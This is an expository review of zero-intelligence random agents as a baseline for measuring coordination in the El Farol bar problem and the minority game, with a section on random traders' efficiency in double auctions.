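# Zero-intelligence agents as a baseline for cooperation in games over shared resources

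## Two games about a limited resource, and the question of cooperation

Many resources can serve only a certain number of users at once: a road, a network link, a feeding ground, a bar with a fixed number of seats. If users decide without communicating, demand will exceed capacity on some days and fall short of it on others. Since the 1990s, economists and physicists have studied whether an observer who knows only how many users turned up each time can tell if they are coordinating. They have mostly used two very simple games. Their usual test compares the fluctuations in attendance with those that zero-intelligence agents would produce, which choose at random, independently of one another and of the past.

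In this problem, agents do better by choosing differently from each other, unlike in more familiar kinds of coordination, such as agreeing on which side of the road to drive. *The minority game* (Kets, 2007), an economist's review of the field, gives the example of commuters choosing between two roads. If they all expect the others to take road A, nobody takes it, and the expectation turns out false because everyone shared it.

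### The El Farol bar problem

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, set out the older of the two games. Each week, one hundred people decide whether to go to a bar, based on El Farol in Santa Fe, without making arrangements with each other. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 of them come. Their only information is the attendance in past weeks, so each person forecasts the attendance, goes if the forecast is below 60 and stays home if it is above. Later papers treat the 60 as a number of seats, the capacity L, and write A for the attendance.

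Arthur wanted a case in which perfect reasoning gives no answer. If a correct forecasting method existed and everybody used it, a forecast of a quiet night would send everybody to the bar and so be wrong. In a later note, *The El Farol Bar Problem*, Arthur likens this to the Liar's Paradox. People can instead try out rules of thumb, which Arthur calls predictors, and keep the ones that work. Suppose the last five weeks brought 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35 people. A customer who assumes this week will match last week expects 35 and goes. One who believes in a five-week cycle expects 76 and stays home. One who mirrors last week's figure around 50 expects 65 and also stays home.

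In Arthur's computer experiments, each of the 100 customers received a random set of predictors (such as 6, 12 or 23) from a pool of several dozen kinds. Customers tracked the accuracy of all their predictors, including those not in use, and acted on the one that was currently most accurate. Attendance never settled, but its average always converged to 60. Arthur explains the average by feedback. If 70% of the predictors in use forecast more than 60 for a long time, only about 30 people would come. Predictors that forecast attendance near 30 would then prove more accurate, and the customers using them would go back to the bar.

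Accuracy is an odd basis for scoring predictors here, though. Challet, Marsili and Ottino point out in *Shedding light on El Farol* that if 59 people come, a forecast of 5 is better than a forecast of 61. A customer who relied on the first would have gone and had a pleasant evening, while one who relied on the second, which was only two off, would have stayed home. They therefore score a predictor by whether following it would have led to the right choice.

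### The minority game

The bar problem is awkward to analyse because Arthur gave only examples of predictors, and the number of possible ones is enormous. In 1997 the physicists Challet and Zhang proposed a simpler version in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. An odd number of agents, N, choose simultaneously between two options, 0 and 1. Each agent in the smaller group wins a point, and the others get nothing. All the agents then learn which option won, but not how many chose it.

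In their 2006 review, *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, De Martino and Marsili describe the minority game as roughly the bar problem with seats for half the population. One difference is that in the minority game, staying home on a crowded night earns a point, just as going on a quiet night does. Manuca, Li and colleagues explain this correspondence in *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games*.

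An agent's memory, m, is the number of past rounds it takes into account. With m = 3, it sees the last three winning options, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories. A strategy is a table that assigns a choice to each history. There are 2⁸ = 256 such tables for m = 3, and more than four billion for m = 5. At the start, each agent draws a few strategies at random, often two, and keeps them for the whole game.

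The table below shows an agent with two strategies, P and Q. P is Challet and Zhang's example, and Q comes from *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses* by Savit, Manuca and Riolo.

| Last three winning options, oldest first | Choice under P | Choice under Q |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 1 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 |
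| 110 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose 101 agents are playing and the last three winning options were 1, 1 and 0. The row for 110 has a 1 under P and a 0 under Q. Both strategies have 14 points so far, so the agent breaks the tie with a coin toss, as Savit and colleagues do, and gets P. It therefore chooses 1, as do 54 others. The other 46 choose 0 and win, so they get a point each and this agent gets nothing.

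After the round, the agent gives a point to every strategy that would have picked the winning option, whether or not it used that strategy. Challet and Zhang call these virtual points, because they record how a strategy would have done, not what the agent has earned. Q gets a point and now leads by 15 to 14. The history shifts by one place, from 110 to 100, and in the next round the agent follows Q, which has a 0 in the row for 100. All the other agents have updated their own strategies' scores in the same way. Many of them may have switched strategies too, so Q earned its points when the crowd behaved somewhat differently.

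Kets works through a small error in the virtual points. Suppose the split had been 51 to 50, with this agent among the 51. Q would still have received its point, but if the agent had followed Q, it would have switched sides, made the other side the majority, and lost. Agents in the standard game ignore their own effect on the result, so they slightly overrate the strategies they are not using.

Some versions make the points proportional to the imbalance between the two sides. Kets reports that most results stay qualitatively the same. De Martino and Marsili score the bar problem this way. Their customers remember only whether the bar was overcrowded on each of the last m nights. If 70 people come to a bar with 60 seats, every strategy whose entry was "stay home" gains 10 points and every strategy with "go" loses 10.

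### Average attendance and the swings around it

How well the agents are using the resource depends on whether average attendance matches capacity and how widely attendance swings around that average. A 60-seat bar that gets 60 people every week has the same average as one that gets 20 and 100 in alternate weeks, but the second bar has 40 empty seats one week and 100 customers having a bad evening the next. Steady attendance is not enough either, since a bar that nobody visits also has steady attendance.

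Arthur's main result concerned average attendance, which Challet and colleagues argue is easy to explain. Customers who ignore all information and go with probability 0.6 will also produce an average attendance of 60. Challet and colleagues think the harder question is whether agents can reduce the fluctuations around that average.

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality Reconsidered* (Fogel, Chellapilla and Angeline, 1999) describes a simulation in which average attendance hid large fluctuations. Before each week's decision, customers revised their forecasting formulas through ten generations of random variation and selection, rather than keeping a fixed set of predictors. In a typical run, attendance averaged 56.4, not very far from 60, but its standard deviation was 17.6. If customers had gone independently with probability 0.6, the standard deviation would have been about 4.9. Fogel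 and colleagues reasonably remark that the mean does not seem a useful description of such a system.

The squared deviation from capacity, the average of (A − L)², combines both properties in one number. It equals the variance of attendance plus the square of the gap between average attendance and capacity. In that run the variance was about 311 and the squared gap about 13, so fluctuations in attendance accounted for nearly all of the squared deviation. Papers on the bar problem often write σ² for the whole squared deviation, while other papers use it for the variance alone, usually called volatility. The two are equal when average attendance equals capacity.

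Swings in attendance are wasteful in either direction. When attendance is below capacity, some of the people who stayed home could have had a seat, and when it is above capacity, the crowd spoils the evening for those who came. The waste is easier to calculate in the minority game. Challet and Zhang compare its two extremes for 1001 players. If one player is alone against 1000, the whole population earns a single point, while a split of 500 against 501 earns it 500. In the round described above, with 46 against 55, four more agents could have changed sides and won, and the 46 would still have earned their points. Where payoffs are proportional to the imbalance, the payoffs of all the agents in a round add up to minus the square of the imbalance, up to a constant, so the variance is the group's average loss.

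For the bar, it is more of a convention to count empty seats and excess customers equally, as the squared deviation does. If five seats are empty, five people miss an evening out, whereas five customers too many spoil the evening for all 65.

### What counts as cooperation

De Martino and Marsili compare a game's fluctuations with those produced by zero-intelligence agents, who act randomly and independently at every step. If the fluctuations are smaller, one can infer that the game's agents are "to some degree cooperating to reduce fluctuations". The name "zero-intelligence" comes from economists' simulations of markets in which traders bid at random. In the minority game, such an agent picks each option with probability 1/2. In Arthur's bar, the natural choice is to go with probability 0.6, so that average attendance matches capacity.

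Even when agents choose independently, their choices partly offset each other by chance, since some happen to go when others stay home. The criterion therefore looks for swings narrower than independent choices would produce, which mean that the choices offset each other more than they would by chance.

Game theory gives another reason to use coin-tossers as the baseline in the minority game. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice, or the probabilities with which they choose. Kets reports that every division of the agents into two groups as equal as possible is an equilibrium, and 101 agents can be divided this way in about 4 × 10²⁹ ways. Agents who cannot talk have no obvious way to settle on the same division. The only equilibrium in which all agents behave alike is the one where each tosses a fair coin. Agents who do better than coin-tossers therefore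 do better than identical players would by reasoning about the game from first principles.

In most of game theory, and in ordinary speech, to cooperate is to give something up for a joint benefit or to keep to an agreement. Players in these games do neither. Challet and Zhang put "cooperation" in their title, yet every player in their game is selfish by definition. Kets stresses that the agents produce low volatility by maximising their own returns, not by cooperating, and that in doing so they happen to come closer to what is efficient for the group. The agents also know nothing about each other as individuals. According to Manuca and colleagues, any coordination between them arises entirely through the public record of which option won.

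Some papers define cooperation by its result. *How To Attain Maximum Profit In Minority Game?* uses "global cooperation" to mean that more players win per round, on average, than would win if everybody chose at random. "Coordination" is a better name for this, because it means that choices fit together so that less of the resource is wasted, whatever the motives. A town where sixty regulars always go to the bar and forty people never do would be perfectly coordinated, even if nobody intended to help anyone else. Savit and colleagues use "emergent coordination" more narrowly, to mean that the agents' choices are not statistically independent, so the probability of one agent choosing an option changes with what the others choose. The sixty regulars would not meet this definition, because none of them responds to anyone else's choice.

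Applying the criterion to published figures also requires checking how a paper codes the choices, because there are two conventions. With 0 and 1, the sum of the choices is the attendance, the number of agents who chose option 1. With −1 and +1, the sum is the difference between the two groups, and many physics papers use the letter A for that as well. In the round above, the first coding gives 55 and the second gives 55 − 46 = 9. The difference always equals twice the attendance minus N, so its variance is four times as large. If N agents toss fair coins, the variance is N/4 in the first coding and N in the second, or 25.25 and 101 for 101 agents. De Martino and Marsili use both codings in the same review, 0 and 1 for the bar and −1 and +1 for the minority game. Dividing the observed variance by the variance under the random baseline makes the results comparable. This fluctuation ratio is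 1 at the random level under either coding, and the criterion is whether it is below 1.

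## How much independent random choosers fluctuate

Calculating the fluctuation ratio requires the variance that zero-intelligence agents would produce in the same game. This variance can be calculated without simulation because it depends only on the number of agents and the probability that each chooses a given option.

### Deriving the random baseline

If a person goes to the bar with probability p, and going counts as 1 and staying home as 0, their average choice is p. The squared distance from that average is (1 − p)² when the person goes and p² when they stay home. The average of the two, weighted by probability, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). This equals 0.25 for p = 0.5, 0.24 for p = 0.6, and zero for someone who always makes the same choice.

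Attendance is the sum of N such choices, so its average is Np. Its variance is the average of its squared deviation from Np. Expanding that square gives the squared deviation of each person's choice, plus products of the deviations for each pair of people. If people choose independently, these products average to zero, because knowing that one person went doesn't change the probability that another did. Only the N squared deviations are left, and the variance of attendance is Np(1 − p). This is the variance of the binomial distribution, in which the probability that exactly k people go is the number of ways to pick k people out of N, times pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ.

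With choices coded −1 and +1, the average becomes N(2p − 1) and the variance is four times as large, 4Np(1 − p). When p = 1/2, the variances under the two codings are N/4 and N, the random levels from the previous section.

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it grows only with the square root of the population. Attendance typically differs from its average by about 5 people among 100 coin-tossers, or 5% of the population, and by about 50 among 10,000, or 0.5%. The variance per agent is 0.25 for any population, so physicists usually plot σ²/N to compare groups of different sizes.

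### A minority game with 101 coin-tossers

In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, Cavagna simulates populations of up to 101 agents and asks when selfish agents can behave in a "better-than-random way", meaning with a variance below N/4. If 101 agents each toss a fair coin, the variance is 25.25 and the standard deviation is about 5. On average, 50.5 agents choose each option, and in roughly two rounds out of three, between 46 and 55 agents choose option 1. The split of 55 to 46 in the earlier example would be ordinary for coin-tossers. The most even split possible, 50 to 51, occurs in about one round in six.

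These swings reduce the number of winners. Attendance is on average 4.0 away from the midpoint of 50.5, so the smaller side has about 46.5 members. At most 50 agents can win, so coin-tossers produce about 3.5 fewer winners per round than the maximum. The same average number of winners follows from each agent's chance of winning. An agent wins if at most 49 of the other 100 pick its side, which happens with probability 0.46, and 101 × 0.46 is about 46.5.

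When N players in a minority game choose by coin toss, the group earns less than N/2 because the winners are always on the smaller side. The shortfall matters most in small groups. A coin-tosser wins with probability 0.38 among 11 players, 0.46 among 101 and 0.49 among 1,001. *Adaptive Learning and Emergent Coordination in Minority Games* (Bottazzi, Devetag and Dosi, 2001) overstates these payoffs. It gives each player's expected payoff as 0.5 and describes the group's payoff as binomial with mean N/2, which is the distribution of attendance at one particular option.

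### A bar with 60 seats

In Arthur's bar, with 100 people and 60 seats, average attendance also has to match capacity. If everybody goes with probability 0.6, average attendance is 60 and the variance is 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24. The standard deviation is 4.9, and attendance differs from capacity by about four people on average.

If everyone tosses a fair coin instead, the variance hardly changes, going from 24 to 25, but average attendance drops to 50. The mean squared deviation from capacity is therefore 25 + 10² = 125, about five times as large, and four fifths of it comes from the average being too low. Volatility alone would show almost no difference between the two groups, though the coin-tossers leave ten seats empty in a typical week.

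If each person goes with probability p, the expected squared deviation is Np(1 − p) + (Np − L)². It is lowest when p = (L − ½)/(N − 1), which is 0.601 in this bar and gives a value of 23.99. Attending with probability L/N is very nearly the best that people can do if they all choose independently and with the same probability.

### Perfect coordination and perfect imitation

Coordinated agents could do far better than random ones. In the minority game, the best outcome is a split of (N − 1)/2 against (N + 1)/2 in every round, or 50 against 51 when N = 101. Attendance is then always half a person from the midpoint, and the average squared distance from it is 0.25, about a hundredth of the random level. In the −1/+1 coding, the difference between the sides is always 1, so Marsili, Challet and Zecchina give σ² = 1 for this case in *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, compared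 with σ² = N for random agents. They measure variance from the midpoint, because variance around the average attendance would be zero if the same 50 agents always chose option 1.

At the other extreme, all the agents choose the same option and nobody wins. If the whole crowd picks each option half the time, attendance is either 0 or 101, and its variance is N²/4, or about 2,550. When deviations are measured from the midpoint, the fluctuation ratio can therefore range from 1/N to N, which here is from about 0.01 to 101.

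Attendance at the bar fluctuates least when exactly 60 people come every week, which gives a squared deviation of zero. If all 100 people instead make the same choice each week, and go in 60% of weeks, average attendance is still 60. But the bar has 40 people too many in some weeks and 60 empty seats in the others, so the squared deviation averages 2,400, a hundred times the level for independent choosers.

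### Which probability the random agents should use

The probabilities so far were chosen for convenience. There are at least four candidates: one half (a fair coin), the ratio of capacity to population (L/N), the fraction of the time the observed agents chose the option, and the probability that rational players would use.

In the minority game, it makes practically no difference whether the random choosers' probability is based on observed frequency, capacity or rational play, because all three give about 1/2. Yeung and Zhang (2008) point out in *Minority Games* that the two actions are symmetric, so average attendance over time is N/2, which makes the observed frequency 1/2. Capacity is within half a person of half the population. Rational players would also choose each action with probability 1/2, provided they all behave alike.

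A symmetric mixed-strategy equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which all players randomise with the same probabilities. Only the fair coin qualifies here. Suppose that 100 of the 101 players choose option 1 with probability 0.55. They will usually crowd that option, so the remaining player does best to choose option 0 every time. Every player would therefore have reason to abandon 0.55, so it is not an equilibrium. The same argument rules out every probability except 1/2. If the others toss fair coins, the remaining player wins with probability 0.46 whichever option they choose, so switching gains nothing.

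Marsili and colleagues call this equilibrium the "random agent state". Giving players access to the history does not change it. Bottazzi and colleagues prove that if players can react to past winning options and all behave alike, every player must still choose each option with probability 1/2 after every possible history. Perfectly rational players with no way to tell themselves apart would therefore fluctuate just as much as zero-intelligence agents, so "zero-intelligence" describes how simple the agents are, not the worst possible performance.

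### Why the bar's equilibrium depends on payoffs

The candidates differ in the bar problem. Arthur specifies when an evening at the bar is enjoyable, but not how enjoyable it is or how unpleasant a crowded one is. Whitehead's (2008) economics thesis, *Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games*, assigns three payoffs: G for an evening at an uncrowded bar, S for staying home and B for an evening at a crowded bar, where G > S > B.

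Consider one person deciding whether to go. Let q be the probability that at most 59 of the other 99 people go, which leaves a seat for one more. Going pays qG + (1 − q)B on average, and staying home pays S. Somebody who is willing to leave the decision to chance must find the two equally good, or they would simply pick the better one. Setting them equal gives

q = (S − B)/(G − B).

Whitehead proves that exactly one probability of going satisfies this condition when everybody uses it. The number of seats determines what counts as a crowd, and the payoffs determine how confident people need to be of avoiding one.

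If a crowded evening is as much worse than staying home as a quiet evening is better, q must be 1/2 and the equilibrium probability is 0.601, almost exactly L/N. If the loss from a crowded evening is nine times the gain from a quiet one, people will go only if they are 90% sure of a seat. That requires everyone to go less often, with probability 0.537. If the gain is nine times the loss, a 10% chance of a seat is enough, so people go with probability 0.662 and the bar is overcrowded in almost nine weeks out of ten. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) uses U for the gain (the enjoyment of an uncrowded bar) and C_A for the loss (the cost of a crowded one). If staying home is worth zero, the condition becomes q = C_A/(U + C_A).

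The table applies the binomial formula to each candidate. The observed frequency comes from a run of Arthur's own program, discussed below.

| Source of the probability (100 people, 60 seats) | Probability of going | Average attendance | Variance | Squared deviation from capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 125 |
| Capacity over population, L/N | 0.6 | 60 | 24 | 24 |
| Frequency observed in Arthur's program | 0.591 | 59.1 | 24.2 | 25 |
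| Equilibrium, crowd costs nine times what quiet gains | 0.537 | 53.7 | 24.9 | 65 |
| Equilibrium, quiet gains nine times what crowd costs | 0.662 | 66.2 | 22.4 | 61 |

The variance is nearly the same in every row because p(1 − p) changes little when p is near 1/2. Almost all the differences in squared deviation come from differences in the average.

A larger population brings the equilibrium probability closer to L/N, but it doesn't reduce the attendance shortfall measured in standard deviations. With 10,000 people, 6,000 seats and the costly crowd, the equilibrium probability is 0.594, very close to 0.6, yet average attendance is still about 63 people short of capacity. That is 1.3 standard deviations, the same as with 100 people, so the squared deviation is still more than two and a half times what it would be if each person attended with probability L/N.

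This equilibrium also leaves the players no better off than if the bar did not exist. Going and staying home give the same average payoff, so everybody gets S on average. It would also be an equilibrium for sixty people to go every week and the other forty never to go, and the sixty regulars would then get G every week. But as in the minority game, players who cannot talk have no obvious way to agree on which sixty should go.

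Learning might lead players to split into those who always go to the bar and those who almost never do. Whitehead proves that this eventually happens in a model where each player effectively draws a ball from an urn, green for going and red for staying home, and then adds balls of that colour in proportion to the payoff. People who go often make the bar crowded for occasional visitors, who are usually disappointed and go even less. This is a good reason to treat the mixed equilibrium as a benchmark rather than a forecast of what experienced players will do.

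### Matching the baseline to the question

L/N is the natural baseline for somebody who runs the resource. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, use it to judge language-model agents that request units of a shared supply, and argue that it suits the safety of the system rather than the individual's payoff. In a small group, L/N can be far from the symmetric equilibrium. In one of their games, three agents share a supply of one unit. An agent wins by requesting when neither of the others does, or by holding back when both of them do. If each agent requests with probability p, requesting wins with probability (1 − p)² and holding back wins with probability p². These are equal only at p = 1/2, so the symmetric equilibrium is 1/2, while L/N is 1/3. The mean squared deviation from capacity is 1 in equilibrium and 0.67 at the baseline. Agents who followed their incentives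 perfectly but could not tell themselves apart would therefore do 50% worse on this measure than agents who requested at random with probability 1/3.

A baseline set to the observed frequency suits the narrower question of whether the agents' choices offset each other more than independent choices made equally often would. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave language-model agents numbers without saying what to do with them. In two of the models, agents with distinct numbers spread simultaneous requests across two servers better than agents with identical ones, though the overall frequency of each choice barely changed. The matched baseline was therefore nearly the same in both cases, so the improvement had to come from the agents' choices offsetting each other more.

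A matched baseline doesn't show whether the average is wrong, though. If the same fifty people go to the 60-seat bar every week, their attendance has zero variance, while independent choosers with the same frequency would have a variance of 25, so the group looks perfectly coordinated. But its squared deviation from capacity is 100, over four times the 24 that random agents achieve with p = 0.6. Both comparisons are correct, because the group has eliminated its fluctuations but leaves ten seats empty every week.

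For this reason, it helps to report more than one baseline. Challet and colleagues do so in their simulations of a 60-seat bar, where the agents' strategies prescribe going half the time on average. They plot random agents who go with probability 1/2 and others who go with probability L/N. The two baselines are the same when the population is 120. With 100 people, their squared deviations are the 125 and 24 calculated above, so a result between those figures would be better than the first baseline but worse than the second.

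Arthur's original simulation does worse than every random rule in the table, including the fair coin. Zambrano (2004), in *The Interplay Between Analytics and Computation in the Study of Congestion Externalities*, ran Arthur's code for 10,000 weeks and found an average attendance of 59.07 with a standard deviation of 12.8. The mean squared deviation from capacity is therefore about 165, nearly seven times what it would be if each customer ignored the past and went with probability L/N = 0.6.

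Zambrano reads the same run more favourably, as evidence that attendance ends up distributed as in a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is from a different game, in which players forecast attendance and lose a point for each person their forecast is off by. In that game's mixed equilibria, median attendance is 60 and the mean is within one person of 60, which fits the run well. But the players randomise independently in equilibrium, so with a mean between 59 and 61, the standard deviation of attendance cannot exceed about 4.9, whatever probabilities they use individually. The standard deviation in the simulated run was more than two and a half times that.

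## What random agents achieve without any coordination

Zero-intelligence agents can help explain why a group does well. If agents who choose at random get the same result under the same rules, the result doesn't require intelligence. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes this as a way to separate the effect of a market's rules from the effect of its traders' strategies. Any result that random traders don't reproduce must depend at least partly on strategy.

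In 1962, the economist Gary Becker showed that consumers who choose at random within their budgets still buy less of a good, on average, when its price rises. For example, somebody with $100 can buy up to 100 apples at $1 each, but only 50 at $2. If every affordable quantity is equally likely, they buy 50 on average at the lower price and 25 at the higher one. Economists usually derive this pattern from rational choice, but the budget limit alone can produce it.

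### Random traders in a double auction

In a double auction, buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and any trader can accept the other side's best offer at any time. Stock exchanges work roughly this way. In laboratory versions, each buyer has a private value for a unit of an unnamed good, and each seller has a private cost. If a buyer with a value of 140 pays 90 to a seller with a cost of 30, the buyer earns 50 and the seller earns 60. Their joint gain is 110 whatever the price. Allocative efficiency is the traders' total gain divided by the largest total gain possible.

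The economist Vernon Smith found in 1962 that people trading like this quickly reach the price at which supply equals demand, even though none of them knows anyone else's value or cost. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls always having thought that this equilibrium came from individuals striving for the largest gain. After the stock market crash of 1987, Sunder taught a course in which students wrote trading programs. The students wanted to compete against a program written by their teacher, so Sunder and Dan Gode wrote one with a single line of code that chose prices at random. A market of twelve copies achieved about 99% of the possible gains, practically the same as the students themselves, so Gode and Sunder suspected a bug and spent months looking for it.

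*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993) compared three kinds of traders in five experimental markets with different values and costs. Unconstrained programs picked any price from 1 to 200 with equal probability, even if it meant trading at a loss. Constrained programs also picked at random, but buyers never bid above their value and sellers never asked for less than their cost. Neither kind of program remembered or learned anything. The third kind of trader was business students, who had four minutes for each trading period, while the programs had 30 seconds.

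*Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* (Duffy, 2006) reports average efficiencies of 78.3% for the unconstrained programs, 97.6% for the students and 98.7% for the constrained programs. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, and that human motivation and thinking have an effect of "second-order magnitude at best".

### Why random bids can be efficient

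*On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) describes a market in which six buyers and six sellers can trade profitably. A seventh buyer has a value of 50 and a seventh seller has a cost of 60, so they should stay out. If a buyer with value v bids at random up to v, and a seller with cost c asks at random between c and 200, the bid reaches the asking price with probability (v − c)²/(2v(200 − c)) when v > c.

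| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Joint gain | Chance that one random bid meets one random ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 30 | 110 | 25% |
| 125 | 35 | 90 | 20% |
| 110 | 40 | 70 | 14% |
| 95 | 45 | 50 | 8% |
| 80 | 50 | 30 | 4% |
| 65 | 55 | 10 | 0.5% |

On any one attempt, the pair with the most to gain is almost fifty times as likely to agree as the pair with the least, so the traders who matter most for efficiency tend to trade early. The total gain is the sum of the buyers' values minus the sum of the sellers' costs, so efficiency is 100% whenever these six buyers and six sellers all trade, regardless of who trades with whom or at what price.

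Most attempts to trade fail, so the traders need many. Sunder illustrates this with one buyer who values a unit at 1 and one seller whose cost is 0. If both quote a random price between 0 and 1, the bid is at least as high as the asking price half the time. A single round therefore achieves 50% of the possible gain on average, and further rounds give the pair more chances to trade.

Efficiency also falls when someone who should have stayed out displaces someone with more to gain. Suppose the buyer with value 1 competes with a very large number of buyers whose value is r, and the highest bidder gets the unit. With so many random bids, the best rival bid is practically r. The first buyer bids less than that with probability r, and the group then loses 1 − r. The expected loss is r(1 − r), which is at most a quarter. A higher r makes a rival more likely to win but reduces the loss when one does.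 This gives the lower bound of 75% on efficiency that Sunder reports for a market where the highest bid wins. If sellers compete as well, the bound rises to 81%.

### Cancelling old offers after each trade

In Gode and Sunder's auction, each trade cancelled all outstanding bids and offers, a rule they described as a simplification. Constrained random traders who had quoted a bad price could then draw a new one. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, call this resampling and test how much it affects efficiency. They simulated 500 markets with 200 traders, each of whom could buy or sell one unit. With the rule, average efficiency was 91.0%. Without it, offers stayed in place until somebody accepted them, so each trader quoted only once, and average efficiency fell to 49.7%. The worst market with resampling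 was more efficient than the best one without it.

An earlier paper by Li Calzi and Pellizzari (2008), *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, also studied traders who learn. Without resampling, refusing to trade at a loss was no longer enough to make the market efficient. Learning sharply improved efficiency in that case, but slightly reduced it when there was resampling.

Random traders in the original comparison already achieved 98.7% of the possible gains, so better traders could add at most 1.3 percentage points. The experiment therefore shows that intelligence was unnecessary in those markets, but not how much it contributes under other rules. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) still draws the general lesson that market structure matters more than the sophistication of the traders. The resampling results support the importance of rules, since changing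 one rule nearly halved efficiency, but they also show that learning can matter a great deal when the rules are less forgiving.

Duffy describes a harder market, studied by Van Boening and Wilcox, in which sellers pay a large cost if they trade at all. As at the bar, whether taking part is worthwhile depends on how many others do, which nobody knows in advance. People traded much less efficiently there than in the standard auction, and random traders did significantly worse than people.

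### Is refusing a loss part of the rules?

Gode and Sunder called the limit on their constrained traders a budget constraint and treated it as part of the market's discipline. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, disagree. An auction can stop buyers from spending money they don't have, but its organisers don't know what the good is worth to each buyer. A buyer who values the good at 65 may have 100 to spend, and only the buyer's own judgement rules out a bid of 80. To enforce the limit, the organisers would have to question buyers about their values, search them and confiscate any cash above those values.

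Gjerstad and Shachat therefore attribute the limit to the traders' rationality, in the minimal sense that they refuse trades that would leave them worse off. They seem to be right, in which case the improvement from 78.3% to 98.7% measures the effect of this minimal rationality, since the auction rules were the same for both kinds of program. Sunder later comes close to accepting the point, describing the limit as a very weak form of individual rationality that is hard to distinguish from a budget constraint. The objection doesn't undermine the finding that traders need no memory, learning or attempt to maximise profit.

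### Prices and profits

Gode and Sunder also claimed, much less convincingly, that prices in the constrained random market converged to equilibrium. Prices did become less variable during each trading period, but Brewer and colleagues attribute this to the order in which traders leave. In their example, the first trade can take place at any price between 30 and 140. Once the five most profitable pairs have traded, the last pair can only agree on a price between 55 and 65, which is close to the equilibrium of 55 to 60. When the next period starts, all the values and costs are restored, and prices are as variable as before.

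Brewer and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping supply and demand constant. Whenever a participant used up a value or a cost, the experimenters passed it to somebody else. In the first of these markets, the variance of students' trade prices fell from 85.5 over the first 100 trades to 6.5 over the last 93. With random traders, it stayed constant over about 1.5 million simulated trades.

Even in an ordinary double auction, random traders' prices vary far more than people's. Gjerstad and Shachat report a median within-period standard deviation of 8.53 for constrained random traders and 1.70 for people with some experience. It was 1.74 in a simple model where traders estimate from past offers how likely a price is to succeed. Cliff and Bruten show in *Zero is Not Enough* that random traders' average price can also differ significantly from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric.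 If every seller's cost equals the equilibrium price, for instance, no trade can take place below it, so the average is too high.

Random traders reproduce some price patterns that economists had explained by strategy. In experiments with people, a price ceiling lowers prices even when it is above the equilibrium price, where it should have no effect. Duffy reports that Gode and Sunder found the same with random traders, for whom a ceiling simply cuts off the top of the range of possible prices. According to Ladley, however, people differ from random traders when the ceiling is introduced after the market has settled at equilibrium. It then has no effect on prices, because people have already learned about the market.

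*Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019) reports that Gode and Sunder proposed measuring traders' intelligence by profit dispersion instead, because efficiency hardly distinguished people from constrained random traders. Profit dispersion is the typical gap between what each trader earns and what they would earn at the equilibrium price. Ladley reports that it tended to fall slightly from one day to the next in the human markets but not in the markets with random traders.

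### Why average attendance matches capacity

Average attendance at El Farol has the same weakness as allocative efficiency, because random agents can match it. Customers who decide independently and go with probability 0.6 produce the same average as Arthur's customers, who seemed to need at least the ability to keep forecasting rules that worked. The random customers still need a source for the 0.6, and Challet and colleagues show that it can come from simply counting the possible forecasts.

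With 100 people, attendance can be any whole number from 0 to 100, so there are 101 possible forecasts. A customer goes to the bar if the forecast is below capacity, which is true of the 60 forecasts from 0 to 59. A customer who picks a forecast at random therefore goes with probability 60/101, or about 0.594. For capacity L and population N, the probability is L/(N + 1), which is close to L/N when N is large.

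Customers in the bar problem use predictors, which give a forecast for every possible history. A predictor that looks back two weeks is a table with 101 × 101 = 10,201 rows, one for each history. Choosing one of the possible tables at random is the same as filling every row with a random number from 0 to 100. On average, 59.4% of the rows will then mean "go". Because there are so many rows, the standard deviation of this share is only about half a percentage point. Almost every possible predictor's forecast therefore means "go" in about L/(N + 1) of the histories.

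If each of the 100 customers uses a different random table, expected attendance is 59.4. Actual attendance tends to be close to this figure because, by the law of large numbers, the average of many independent choices tends to be close to the probability behind them.

Choosing the most accurate predictor doesn't change this when the history is new. The rows of a random table are unrelated, so a predictor's accuracy on past histories has no bearing on its forecast for a new one. With five weeks of memory there are over ten billion possible histories, and exact repeats are rare. Customers who follow their best predictor therefore behave almost exactly like zero-intelligence agents who attend with probability 0.594.

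Challet and colleagues call reaching the right average a trivial result that needs no intelligence, and they judge coordination by the fluctuations around it instead.

### How the predictors are drawn

The counting argument assumes that customers draw from all possible predictors with equal probability, but nearly all possible predictors are absurd. One might forecast an attendance of 12 after weeks of 58 and 61, but 93 after weeks of 58 and 62. Arthur's customers drew from a few dozen kinds of sensible rules, and counting all possible predictors doesn't show how often those rules would send people to the bar.

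Sensible-looking rules can also be biased. Fogel and colleagues, for example, used forecasts that were weighted sums of past attendance. If the weights add up to 1.2 and attendance has been around 60, the forecast is 72 and the customer stays home. Challet and colleagues therefore suggest that reasonable predictors should at least prescribe going L/(N + 1) of the time on average. But this assumes the right average instead of deriving it by counting. They also doubt whether anyone can define this requirement in advance, because the histories to average over depend on how the game goes.

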